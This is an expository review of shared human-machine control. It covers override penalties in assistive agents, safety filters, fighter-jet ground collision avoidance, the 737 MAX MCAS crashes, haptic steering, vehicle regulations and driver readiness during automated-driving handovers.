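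They tested the methods on two video games. In *Lunar Lander* the player fires engines to set a spacecraft down gently, and in *Super Mario Bros.* she runs and jumps through a level. Four programs played the part of the human pilot in the first game:

- one did nothing at all
- one played well but had an 80% chance of repeating its previous action
- one played well but had a 25% chance of taking a random action
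- one only fired its side engines to move towards the landing site.

For *Super Mario Bros.* they used only an error-prone player of the third kind. They trained ten assistants for each setting and tested each assistant over 100 games. They compared these with a 2018 method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which lets the person's action through unless its estimated value falls too far below that of the best available action.

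The plain penalty did best, generally reaching a given score with the fewest overrides. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of actions. In *Lunar Lander*, it overrode actions more often when the craft was falling fast or tilting steeply, as one would hope.

The budget method did about as well as the older method for three of the pilots, but very badly for the one that kept repeating itself. That pilot took far longer to land, so the same number of overrides had to cover many more steps. A budget suits tasks of predictable length, so it may work poorly for the people who most need help, because they are often slow.

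The assistant trained with the self-adjusting penalty scored well but often overrode the pilot, whatever limit the user had set. Tan and colleagues say a user can set the limit to 0.1 if she doesn't want to lose control more than 10% of the time, but they concede that the method can't serve a user who wants very few interventions. They explain that the assistant still overrides whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. That explanation is incomplete, because with a limit of zero the update can only raise $\lambda$, so the penalty should eventually outweigh the benefit of any override. Perhaps training ended before $\lambda$ grew that large.

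These experiments used simulated pilots rather than people, although there is an interactive demonstration. The simulated pilots don't get annoyed, give up or change how they play in response to repeated corrections. Tan and colleagues call the number of interventions a reasonable proxy for the user's experience, but their results can't show whether it is.

### Charging for the size of an override

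A cost per override treats a slight steering correction and a violent swerve as equally intrusive. The alternative is to charge for how far the machine departs from what the person asked for. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) takes a similar approach in a lane-change assistant, using an adjustable penalty on the machine's effort. It recommends a high penalty for cautious drivers or dense traffic and a low one for aggressive drivers or open roads. The advice about dense traffic is debatable, because a high penalty protects the driver's comfort and authority but restrains the machine where there is least room for a mistake.

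A safety filter charges for size too, but it treats safety as a constraint and not as one more cost. At each step it picks the permitted action closest to the person's:

$$\min_u\,(u-u_h)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\text{next}} \in S$$

The person's action is $u_h$, the action that takes effect is $u$, and $S$ is a set of safe states from which some available action always keeps the system inside $S$. If $u_h$ keeps the system in $S$, the filter leaves it unchanged, so $u = u_h$.

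Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary van 50 metres ahead. She brakes at 3 m/s², which isn't enough, and would hit the van at 10 metres per second. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s². Three rules for helping her all prevent the crash, in quite different ways:

| Rule | Braking added to hers | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per overridden step, planned ahead | 5 m/s² | first 10 m | 0.6 s |
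| Squared size of the override, planned ahead | 1.5 m/s² at first, fading to 0 | all 50 m | 5.4 s |
| Safety filter, one step at a time | 5 m/s² | last 10 m | 1.6 s |

To stop in time, the car needs full braking over 10 of the 50 metres, or less added braking over a longer stretch. A fixed cost per overridden step is the same for a hard correction as for a soft one, so the machine brakes fully. It does this at the start, when the car is moving fastest and covers the 10 metres in the fewest steps. If the machine acts ten times a second, it needs to override 6 steps. If a crash at any speed costs 60, the machine steps in when $\lambda$, the cost per overridden step, is below 10, and otherwise lets the driver hit the van.

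The filter does nothing for the first 40 metres, because until then full braking would still stop the car. It then brakes as hard as it can. Its objective penalises large corrections, but it still makes one because it looks only one step ahead and so doesn't begin braking gently earlier. A machine that planned further ahead with the same squared penalty would add a little braking from the beginning.

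The big advantage of waiting is that the driver can still correct her own mistake. If she notices it 20 metres from the van and brakes at 5.5 m/s², she stops in time and the filter never intervenes. Both planning rules would already have overridden her, based on a prediction that she would keep braking too gently. The filter needs only a reliable figure for how hard the car can brake, not a prediction of what she will do.

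*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter of this kind and tests it on 66 people, who used a joystick to steer a simulated robot through a maze, once with the filter and once without. Nobody collided when the filter was on. Participants also finished faster with it, even though the comparison left out the time that unassisted players lost to collisions, and they reported less effort and frustration.

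Participants agreed more strongly that the robot accurately followed their actions when the filter was on, although that was the only condition in which it sometimes didn't. This is good evidence that people tolerate small, well-timed corrections, at least in a game. They may also have been judging whether the robot went where they wanted, which is easier when it doesn't crash.

One participant said the filter led them to choose shorter, more aggressive routes. People who played with the filter first were slower when they later played without it, which Chaubey and colleagues take as a possible sign of reliance. A cost on the size of each override doesn't capture either effect.

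*Assistron* (2026) looks for the moments in a task when the user's explicit input should directly influence what the robot does. Many other systems instead give the user more authority when the robot is likely to fail.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The US Air Force attributed 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of F-16 losses to such accidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Warnings had not solved the problem, since an unconscious pilot can't respond to them. The Air Force, NASA and their partners developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes control, flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

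The system predicts the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain and intervenes at the last moment when recovery is still possible. The autopilot then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, ranks doing no harm as the first design criterion, not impeding the pilot as the second, and preventing collisions, the purpose of the system, as the third and last.

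In practice, the first two criteria in that ranking work as limits, and engineers prevent as many collisions as they can within them. Taken literally, the ranking would rule the system out, because an aircraft without automatic recovery never makes an unwanted recovery. According to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction for software developers, the system switches itself off if it can't verify the reading from its orientation sensors, and does nothing if it can't be sure that a collision is imminent.

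*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers found out how late an automatic recovery had to start before pilots would stop objecting to it. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort, and rated their anxiety. A recovery that starts after that limit won't strike a pilot as a nuisance, but it must still start early enough to avoid the ground. The time between those two limits is the nuisance budget. It is measured in seconds, whereas the budget of Tan and colleagues is a number of overrides.

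This is a better way to set a threshold than guessing $\lambda$, because a designer can measure when pilots would have acted themselves. The approach also requires such a violent recovery because a gentler one would have to start earlier, when a competent pilot might still have a good reason to fly toward a mountain.

In a test series that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried the system. Jackman (2016) reports on the fourth confirmed rescue in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. By May 2020 the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft, according to a statement by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, that Defence Blog reproduced. The F-16 had no accident of this type for more than eight years after the system was installed,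 according to the FAA VAIL Project.

These figures come from organisations that built, bought or promote the system, and counting a rescue requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. But there is little doubt when an aircraft is diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. The researchers also worry that a pilot who believes the system will always save her may fly more aggressively. The cockpit display makes this easier because two arrows on it move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Participants in the maze study had the same temptation with much less at stake.

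### MCAS and the limits of a price

In September 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans to put automatic ground collision avoidance on airliners in the near future. Boeing's 737 MAX already had software that could overrule its pilots, but by pushing the nose down rather than pulling it up. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

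That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On the Lion Air flight, the crew raised the nose more than twenty times, and MCAS kept pushing it back down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators identified MCAS's repeated activations, triggered by a single faulty sensor, as a central cause.

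MCAS fails the first criterion on Skoog's list. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the software used only one at a time and didn't compare them. It also didn't take the pilots' corrections into account. A crew reversing an action for the tenth time is strong evidence that the action is wrong, yet MCAS kept responding to the same false reading as if it were a new emergency.

A penalty on each override would not necessarily have helped. A machine with a false reading of an imminent stall would calculate a $\Delta$ far above any reasonable $\lambda$, so it would override the pilot every time. Penalties prevent overrides only when the calculated gain is small, so they do nothing about large errors the machine cannot detect. A hard budget still limits overrides in that case, because it applies however large the calculated gain is. The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020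 includes such a budget, which lets MCAS act only once each time the angle gets too steep. The redesign also compares the two sensors and limits how far the software can move the tail.

### Accidents that restraint allows

With any penalty above zero, the machine will sometimes fail to intervene when intervening would have helped. If $\lambda$ is 3, it won't override the person for an expected improvement of 3 points or less, even when that improvement comes from removing a small chance of a serious accident. Over millions of drives, a few of these accidents will happen, and the victims' families could fairly say that the machine had calculated the risk and did nothing.

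The designers of Auto GCAS accept this. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record. Suppose a version that intervened more readily could prevent all of them, but its false recoveries led pilots to switch it off on 5% of flights. If accidents were equally likely on every flight, it would prevent only 95%. Having it off on just 2% of flights would cancel its advantage. The actual result would probably be worse, since pilots would have most reason to switch it off when flying low among mountains, where they need it most.

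False recoveries can also do harm directly. The FAA VAIL Project points out that repeated false recoveries can distract or disorient a pilot, which is how many of these accidents begin. Because nearly all low flying ends safely, a recovery system has many more opportunities to intervene needlessly than to prevent a crash.

This reply depends on how often people switch such systems off, and the evidence on that is thin. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) says that operators of small civil aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that give too many false alarms, but it doesn't say how often. The reply is also weaker for a machine that is rarely wrong and that the user can't easily disable. For example, it justifies some restraint in emergency braking, but less than in a fighter aircraft.

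Small civil aircraft can't climb as steeply as fighters, so a recovery has to begin earlier, and more of the recoveries will seem unnecessary. One remedy is to give the machine more escape maneuvers. An F-16 always levels its wings and pulls up, but a light aircraft can also climb while turning left or right, so the machine can safely wait longer before deciding. LeClair and colleagues report that an experimental system based on NASA software caused few nuisance activations in 53 flights. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a success rate of 99.88% and no nuisance activations in computer simulations of a type of safety filter.

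*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) reports less encouraging results for a version of the NASA system tuned for light aircraft. This version protects very well but activated unnecessarily on more than 30% of flights, especially around airports. Every landing is a deliberate descent towards the ground, so the system has to allow descents near runways that it should prevent elsewhere. Making it wait longer near runways would remove many of the false activations, but a light aircraft in real trouble on its approach might then be too low to climb away when the system acted.

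## What it costs a person to override the machine

In the cost model for takeovers, the Lion Air crew would have incurred the takeover cost $h$ each time they tried to override MCAS. But $h$ combines several burdens that have different remedies. A person may have to push against a motor. She has to notice the problem and decide what to do while there is still time. Afterwards she may have to manage without the machine, and others may blame her if she was wrong to override it.

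### Pushing against a motor

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, and each responds to the other's force. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compare it to two people moving a piece of furniture. Each party acts roughly like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle it prefers. If the driver's stiffness is $k_d$ and the motor's is $k_a$, and we ignore the resistance of the tyres, the wheel settles at

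$$\theta = \frac{k_d\,\theta_d + k_a\,\theta_a}{k_d + k_a}$$

where $\theta_d$ and $\theta_a$ are the angles they prefer. This is the weighted average of blended control, with the machine's share $w$ equal to $k_a/(k_d+k_a)$. The driver can change that share at any moment. She tightens her grip and tenses her arms to take authority, and relaxes to give it back.

A driver who holds the wheel at 10 degrees while the motor steers toward 0 has to counter the motor's full torque. At 0.5 newton-metres per degree, that is 5 newton-metres, or 26 newtons at the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across. A motor twice as stiff would require 53 newtons, just over the 50-newton limit for driver assistance.

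Bhardwaj and colleagues used a wheel of that size in a driving simulator. Its motor could produce up to 66 newton-metres, or about 350 newtons at the rim, so drivers could override it only because of the software. The software increased the motor's resistance with the size of the gap between the wheel's actual angle and the automation's target angle, and with the time the gap lasted. With their settings, the resistance to a constant gap would double after half a second, which makes a quick nudge much easier than a sustained correction. However, the automation also planned a new path from the wheel's actual position every 0.3 seconds, so its target could move towards the driver's.

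Bhardwaj and colleagues compared haptic shared control with an autopilot that the driver could disengage by pressing a button, and with an "active safety" system that took the wheel only when it predicted a collision. Eleven people drove along a winding road at a constant 10 metres per second. Ten obstacles stood on the centreline, and each came into view 40 metres ahead. On every run, the driver couldn't see two of the obstacles, and the automation couldn't detect two others. The table gives the number of obstacles hit.

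| Scheme | Visible to both | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot with a button | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

When driving alone, the people and the automation each hit every obstacle hidden from them and no others, so together they could in principle have avoided them all. Haptic shared control came closest, with 6 hits in total, against 10 for the autopilot and 22 for active safety. The choice of scheme had no statistically significant effect on total hits, but it did affect hits on obstacles hidden from the driver significantly, and active safety was clearly the worst there.

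Participants often wouldn't let go of the wheel when the motor tried to steer them around something they couldn't see. The researchers had told them in advance that the automation might help with invisible obstacles, and had made the motor 25% to 38% stronger than in the haptic scheme so that it could overpower their steering. It often failed to, and hidden obstacles hit under active safety make up half of all the hits in the table. An easy override helps only when the person is right, and here the people who resisted the motor were wrong.

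Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a steer-by-wire car could have avoided these obstacles without overpowering the driver's hands, although returning control to her might take longer. They didn't measure how hard participants pushed, so the experiment shows how well each scheme worked but not how much effort it took.

### Noticing in time

The simulator also recorded how far the car was from an obstacle when it had moved a metre off the centreline. When only the driver could see the obstacle, this distance averaged 11.0 metres with active safety, 9.7 with haptic shared control and 8.3 with the autopilot. At 10 metres per second, having to take over from the autopilot delayed drivers by about 0.27 seconds compared with already being in control. They also swerved further from the centreline, as people do when they start late.

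Holding the wheel didn't solve this problem. With haptic shared control, the car moved aside 2.4 metres later when the automation had missed the obstacle than when both the driver and the automation could see it. Bhardwaj and colleagues think the participants were waiting for the automation to act. When the automation misses an obstacle, the motor keeps the car in its lane, so the driver feels nothing unusual through the wheel and has to notice that a movement is missing.

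These delays are probably shorter than in ordinary driving, because participants knew the automation would miss one obstacle in five and met a new obstacle every few seconds. Drivers who have stopped expecting faults can take much longer to respond.

A designer can also change whether the driver has to act to refuse a manoeuvre. Under Regulation 171, if the car proposes a lane change that needs the driver's confirmation, she can refuse by doing nothing. If the car starts the lane change itself, UNECE requires at least three seconds' notice where possible. To refuse the same manoeuvre, she then has to see the message, judge the traffic and override the car before the lane change begins.

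### How the machine's aims add to the driver's effort

Some designers shift authority by changing how much weight each party's cost function gives to keeping the car on its path. A small example shows why this affects the cost of overriding. Suppose the driver wants the car to move one metre to the left, to give the people at the roadworks more room, and the machine wants it to stay where it is. Each minimises its squared distance from the position it wants, multiplied by a weight $q$, plus the square of its own steering effort $u$:

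$$J_d = q_d(x-1)^2 + u_d^2, \qquad J_a = q_a x^2 + u_a^2, \qquad x = u_d + u_a$$

Here $x$ is how far the car moves. If each party chooses its best effort given the other's, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, then

$$x = \frac{q_d}{1+q_d+q_a}, \qquad u_d = (1+q_a)\,x.$$

With the driver's weight $q_d$ set to 4, the results are:

| Machine's weight $q_a$ | Distance moved | Driver's effort |
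|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 m | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 m | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.44 m | 2.22 |

The driver must exert $1 + q_a$ units of effort for each metre. The designer may have chosen $q_a$ only to make the car keep its lane accurately, but it also determines how much effort overriding takes. This happens even if the machine's objective includes no override penalty.

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, use a more detailed version of this game to return control to a driver over five seconds. They multiply the driver's weights by $\alpha$ and the machine's by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the driver's share of authority. In an instant switch, $\alpha$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the start. In their adaptive method, it depends on how far the car is from its planned path:

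$$\alpha = 1 - \min(0.5 + k_1\varepsilon_y + k_2\varepsilon_\psi,\; 1)$$

The error $\varepsilon_y$ is the car's sideways distance from the path, and $\varepsilon_\psi$ is the angle between the car's heading and the path. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the machine responds.

Shehmar and colleagues tested the adaptive method on a simulated car changing lanes at 120 kilometres per hour. They had ten people drive in a simulator to estimate each driver's weights, then used models of those drivers, not the people themselves, to compare the methods. In a double lane change, sharing authority equally throughout the transition reduced a combined measure of path error, sideways slip and driver steering by 10.64% compared with an instant switch. The adaptive method reduced it further. For the model of one participant in a single lane change, the steering input ranged from −2.0 to 1.9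 with the instant switch and from −0.9 to 0.9 with the adaptive method.

Much of this may not carry over to a real car. Designers can change the machine's weights in software, but they can't make a driver care half as much about where the car goes. The simulated driver and machine also follow the same path, so neither has a reason to override the other.

If the driver and the machine disagreed, the adaptive method could make matters worse. It gives the machine more authority as the car moves away from the planned path, on the assumption that the driver is struggling. But a driver steering around something the machine has missed also deviates from the path. In the small example, if her deviation raised $q_a$ from 1 to 4, the effort per metre would rise from 2 to 5 just when she needed to override.

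The formula also never gives the driver more than half the authority during the five-second transition. She then receives the rest at once, which is a smaller version of the abrupt switch the method was meant to replace.

### Limits and thresholds

The 50-newton limit in Regulation 171, as it entered into force in September 2024, applies to ordinary steering assistance. In 2018, UNECE amended Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, to set the same limit for emergency steering, where the car swerves to avoid a collision. Regulation 79 has also long given the driver final authority over steering assistance. Under the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver can always override the assistance by a deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

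That principle assumes that the vehicle has a steering wheel. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), that lets automated vehicles without manual controls gain approval under Regulation 79. A person in such a vehicle cannot override the steering by force, because there is no wheel to turn.

The 50 newtons are a maximum, so a car that gave way at 5 newtons would also be within it. But a lower threshold means that a knee or a sleeve will switch off the steering more often, while a higher one means that a deliberate correction takes longer to work. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second increases her force on the wheel by 100 newtons per second. The car gives way after 0.1 seconds and 3 metres if the threshold is 10 newtons, and after 0.5 seconds and 15 metres if it is 50. If she must also hold that force for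 0.2 seconds, so that a brief knock doesn't switch off the steering, the car travels another 6 metres.

The best threshold depends on the chance $P$ that a push is deliberate. Let $c_i$ be the cost of ignoring a deliberate push and $c_r$ the cost of giving way to an accidental one. The car should give way when

$$P\,c_i > (1-P)\,c_r.$$

Suppose $c_i$ is 10. If the driver is watching the road, she can quickly correct an accidental disengagement, so $c_r$ might be only 2, and the car should give way once $P$ exceeds 0.17. If she is looking at her phone, nobody may be steering after the disengagement. With $c_r$ at 30, the car should wait until $P$ exceeds 0.75. An inattentive driver's pushes are also less likely to be deliberate. Both points support the requirement in UNECE Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, that the threshold vary with signs of attention. The rule works badly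 for a driver who looks up from her phone, sees a lorry drifting into her lane and grabs the wheel. She intends to override the car, but it may still be using the threshold for an inattentive driver.

Haptic shared control avoids much of this trade-off because it doesn't need a threshold. A deliberate push takes effect immediately, and if an accidental touch moves the wheel slightly, the motor moves it back. But the driver has to keep pushing for as long as she wants to steer differently from the motor. Regulation 171 permits this kind of design, since the assistance may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority.

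### Losing the assistance afterwards

When a driver brakes harder than the car, the speed assistance stays off until she turns it back on. This can make a small correction not worth making. Suppose slowing slightly for a merging car is worth 1 point to her, and pressing the pedal subtracts 0.2. If controlling the speed herself and then turning the assistance back on subtracts another 1.5, she is better off not braking. If the assistance resumed automatically, she would brake.

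The rule is still sensible, because whatever made her brake may remain in front of her, and a car that resumed its set speed could accelerate towards it. After she has used the accelerator, resuming usually means slowing down, which is presumably why the assistance may then come back without her help. A designer could make the assistance easier to restore after braking by putting the button within reach of her thumb, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did in their autopilot scheme.

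### Blame and deference

A driver who wrongly overrides a machine has taken an action that other people can point to, while one who lets a faulty machine carry on has only failed to act. If people judge the wrong override more harshly, drivers have more to lose by overriding, even though nothing about the road has changed.

Let $m$ be the chance that the machine is wrong, $L$ the harm from either mistake, $b_o$ the blame for a mistaken override and $b_d$ the blame for mistaken deference. Leaving out the effort of overriding, the person should override when

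$$m(L + b_d) > (1-m)(L + b_o).$$

If $L$ is 10 and nobody assigns any blame, she should override whenever $m$, the probability that the machine is wrong, exceeds 0.5. If a mistaken override brings 10 points of blame and mistaken deference brings none, she should override only if $m$ exceeds 0.67. At 0.6, she would let the machine continue even though she thinks it is probably making a mistake. If all the blame fell on mistaken deference instead, she would override once $m$ passed 0.33, and most of her overrides near that threshold would be wrong.

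Under Regulation 171, responsibility stays with the driver whether she intervenes or not. In principle, this makes $b_o$ and $b_d$ equal and returns the threshold to one half. After a crash, however, the evidence may count more against a driver who overrode the system, because an override leaves a clear trace in the car's data, while it can be hard to establish that a driver should have intervened and didn't.

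The same problem arises in decision support, where a machine recommends and a person decides. A hospital might require doctors to write down a reason when they reject an automated drug recommendation but not when they accept one. To test the effect, the hospital could assign the requirement at random and include some recommendations it knows are faulty. A fall in rejections alone would not show whether the policy helped, because doctors might be accepting more good advice, more bad advice or both.

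A result like that would apply best to slow decisions in a vehicle, such as whether to leave the automation on as the weather gets worse. It would apply less well to a driver who grabs the wheel, because she has no time to think about who will blame her. She can also override the car a little, feel what happens and stop, whereas a doctor usually has to accept or reject a recommendation before seeing its effect. The simulator participants who wouldn't let go of the wheel show that people at the controls can also defer too little, though they faced neither a real crash nor blame for one.

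### What a low number of overrides means

All these costs make it hard to interpret how often people override a machine. If we leave out accidental and mistaken overrides, the expected number is

$$N = M \times n \times a \times p$$

where $M$ is the number of times the machine needs correcting, $n$ the chance that the person notices, $a$ the chance that she then attempts an override and $p$ the override probability. The table compares three imaginary cars over the same distance.

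| Car | $M$ | $n$ | $a$ | $p$ | Overrides | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good automation | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 |
| Costly to override | 40 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 8 | 32 |
| Inattentive driver | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 92 |

All three produce about eight overrides, but the third leaves 46 times as many errors uncorrected as the first. A manufacturer that reported only the number of overrides, as published disengagement figures do, could not tell them apart. That number could fall after a change that made the car more dangerous, such as a stiffer steering wheel.

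Bhardwaj and colleagues could tell good teamwork from a lack of intervention because they had created the faults and knew how many there were. Engineers can do the same on a test track, though drivers who know they are in a test will probably pay more attention than usual. On public roads, a camera that follows the driver's gaze gives some idea of $n$. Force sensors could help with $a$ and $p$ by recording pushes that were too weak to take effect. For approval testing, GlobalAutoRegs' *01 series of amendments* describes a proposal to let testers measure the overriding force with a sensor inside the car or an external device such as a steering robot.

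A manufacturer could also soften the steering in half of an otherwise identical fleet. If the drivers of those cars made deliberate corrections more often, the stiffer steering had been discouraging corrections. If the number stayed the same, the manufacturer would still need the gaze data to tell whether the drivers had little to correct or weren't looking.

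## Handing control to an operator who has stopped paying attention

A gaze-tracking camera can show whether a driver was looking at the road, but not whether she could have taken over. The difference matters most in a handover, because the car is about to stop driving. In the cost model for takeovers, the car can calculate the driver's takeover cost $h$ in advance. In practice, $h$ is small if she has been following the traffic and very large if she has just woken up, and the car has to choose what to do without reliable information about which case applies.

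A driver is ready if she can drive safely from the moment she receives control. Readiness is separate from the override probability $p$, the chance that an attempt to take over takes effect. A sleeping driver who slumps onto the wheel may well switch off the automation without being ready to drive. Banik and Hovakimyan include alertness in $p$, but their model counts every agreed handover as a success, so it can't represent an operator who accepts control but isn't ready to use it.

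### Why reliable automation erodes attention

If a car needs correcting once in ten hours, a three-second glance at a phone coincides with an error about once in 12,000 glances. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, that falls to once in 120,000. The driver correctly learns from each harmless glance that looking away is usually safe. As the car improves, her own experience gives her less reason to watch it.

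Even a driver determined to watch the road finds it hard, because vigilance declines during long periods of passive monitoring. Drivers who steer by hand have to look where they are going, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automated steering breaks this link between gaze and movement. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers looked further ahead when the car steered, then drove less steadily after taking over. At Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering society SAE, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. According to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers using hands-off Level 2 automation also look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at areas critical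 to safety.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied how people change as they get used to a partially automated car. In a simulator, 45 people drove a 25-minute city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. They could take their hands off the wheel, but a gaze monitor warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time or for ten seconds in any thirty. The car drove faultlessly for 22 of them, but five times per drive it alerted the other 23 that it had reached a limit and they had to take over.

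Late in the fifth drive, the car failed without warning. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier, while the display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
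| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Participants looked away from the road for about 20% of every drive, so the monitor may have held the total down. Individual glances seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though Nkusi and colleagues didn't test that trend statistically. Even with the monitor, more than a quarter of the participants hit the barrier or came very close to it, although an attentive driver had plenty of time to stop.

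People who had experienced announced limits reacted significantly sooner. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such limits help to keep drivers attentive, and recommend that cars err on the side of warning too often. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two groups took part in separate studies months apart rather than in one randomised experiment, and the second group trusted the car less even before its first drive.

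Five drives also give a driver little experience with a car. Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week trials on real roads in which drivers became more likely each week to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel while the automation was on. Those cars had 2017 systems, with older methods of monitoring the driver.

### Different ways of being unready

A camera easily detects when a driver looks away from the road to read a message on her phone, and a loud tone will usually bring her eyes back.

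A driver whose mind is wandering may still keep her eyes on the road, staring at the brake lights ahead while she plans dinner. A monitor that checks only the direction of her gaze would classify her as attentive. Mind-wandering is common. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving* found rates of 49% among risky drivers and 36% among safe ones during a one-hour simulated drive through city streets and suburbs.

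Drowsiness slows a person down even when she is trying to concentrate. A tone can wake a sleeping driver, but it can't remove the grogginess that follows, which researchers call sleep inertia. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* studied this by having people sleep in a driving simulator and issuing a takeover request after 5 to 60 minutes. A driver could still be in a poor state to drive for some minutes after waking, even with her eyes open and her hands on the wheel.

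Situation awareness is a driver's knowledge of what is going on around the car, such as whether there is a lorry in the next lane and how fast it is closing. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* says that drivers have probably lost it before the takeover request arrives, especially if they have been talking or using a phone. They don't regain it as soon as they look up, and the tone that prompts them to look gives no information about the traffic around them.

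A driver taking over also needs to know what the car is doing. If she wrongly believes it is still steering, she isn't ready, even if she can see every vehicle on the road. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people use a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a public highway. A hidden person simulated the automation, a method known as "Wizard-of-Oz". Some participants switched off Level 2 by accident, and some were unsure which mode they were in after leaving Level 3.

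### The time to touch the controls

Most research on handovers measures how quickly people respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

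Comparing conditions within the same study gives a better idea of what makes people slow:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s |
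| More time available to take over | +1.35 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues couldn't include drowsiness itself in their wider analysis, because many of the studies didn't record it.

The last row shows that people take longer to take over when they have more time, which complicates using takeover time as a measure of readiness. The average of nearly 20 seconds comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where participants presumably saw no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to. Zhang and colleagues say future research should separate the two.

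They also found that mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect on takeover time. Such tasks still seem more likely to be harmful than harmless, because a preoccupied driver may grab the wheel as fast as anyone else but drive worse afterwards. The meta-analysis can't settle this because it covered how long people took to take over and not how well they drove, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

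### The time to drive safely again

Researchers disagree about when a takeover has happened. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two interpretations. Some researchers say it happens when the driver physically returns to the controls, for example by putting her hands on the wheel. Others wait for her first conscious input, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second, partly because the time people need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations.

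That is an improvement, but a startled driver who jerks the wheel also turns it more than 2 degrees. *Steering through Time* (2026) measures readiness by the time to the first steering, braking or accelerator input, so even a panicked swerve counts as readiness. Liang and colleagues report that tight deadlines tend to produce short takeover times and poor driving, so an unusually fast response may be a sign of poor driving.

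According to *Highly automated driving*, which studies the mental abilities behind a successful takeover, the main difficulty is starting to perceive and think about the traffic again, rather than moving the controls. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore measures reaction time separately from takeover quality, which it assesses using both the driver's own opinion and objective measures.

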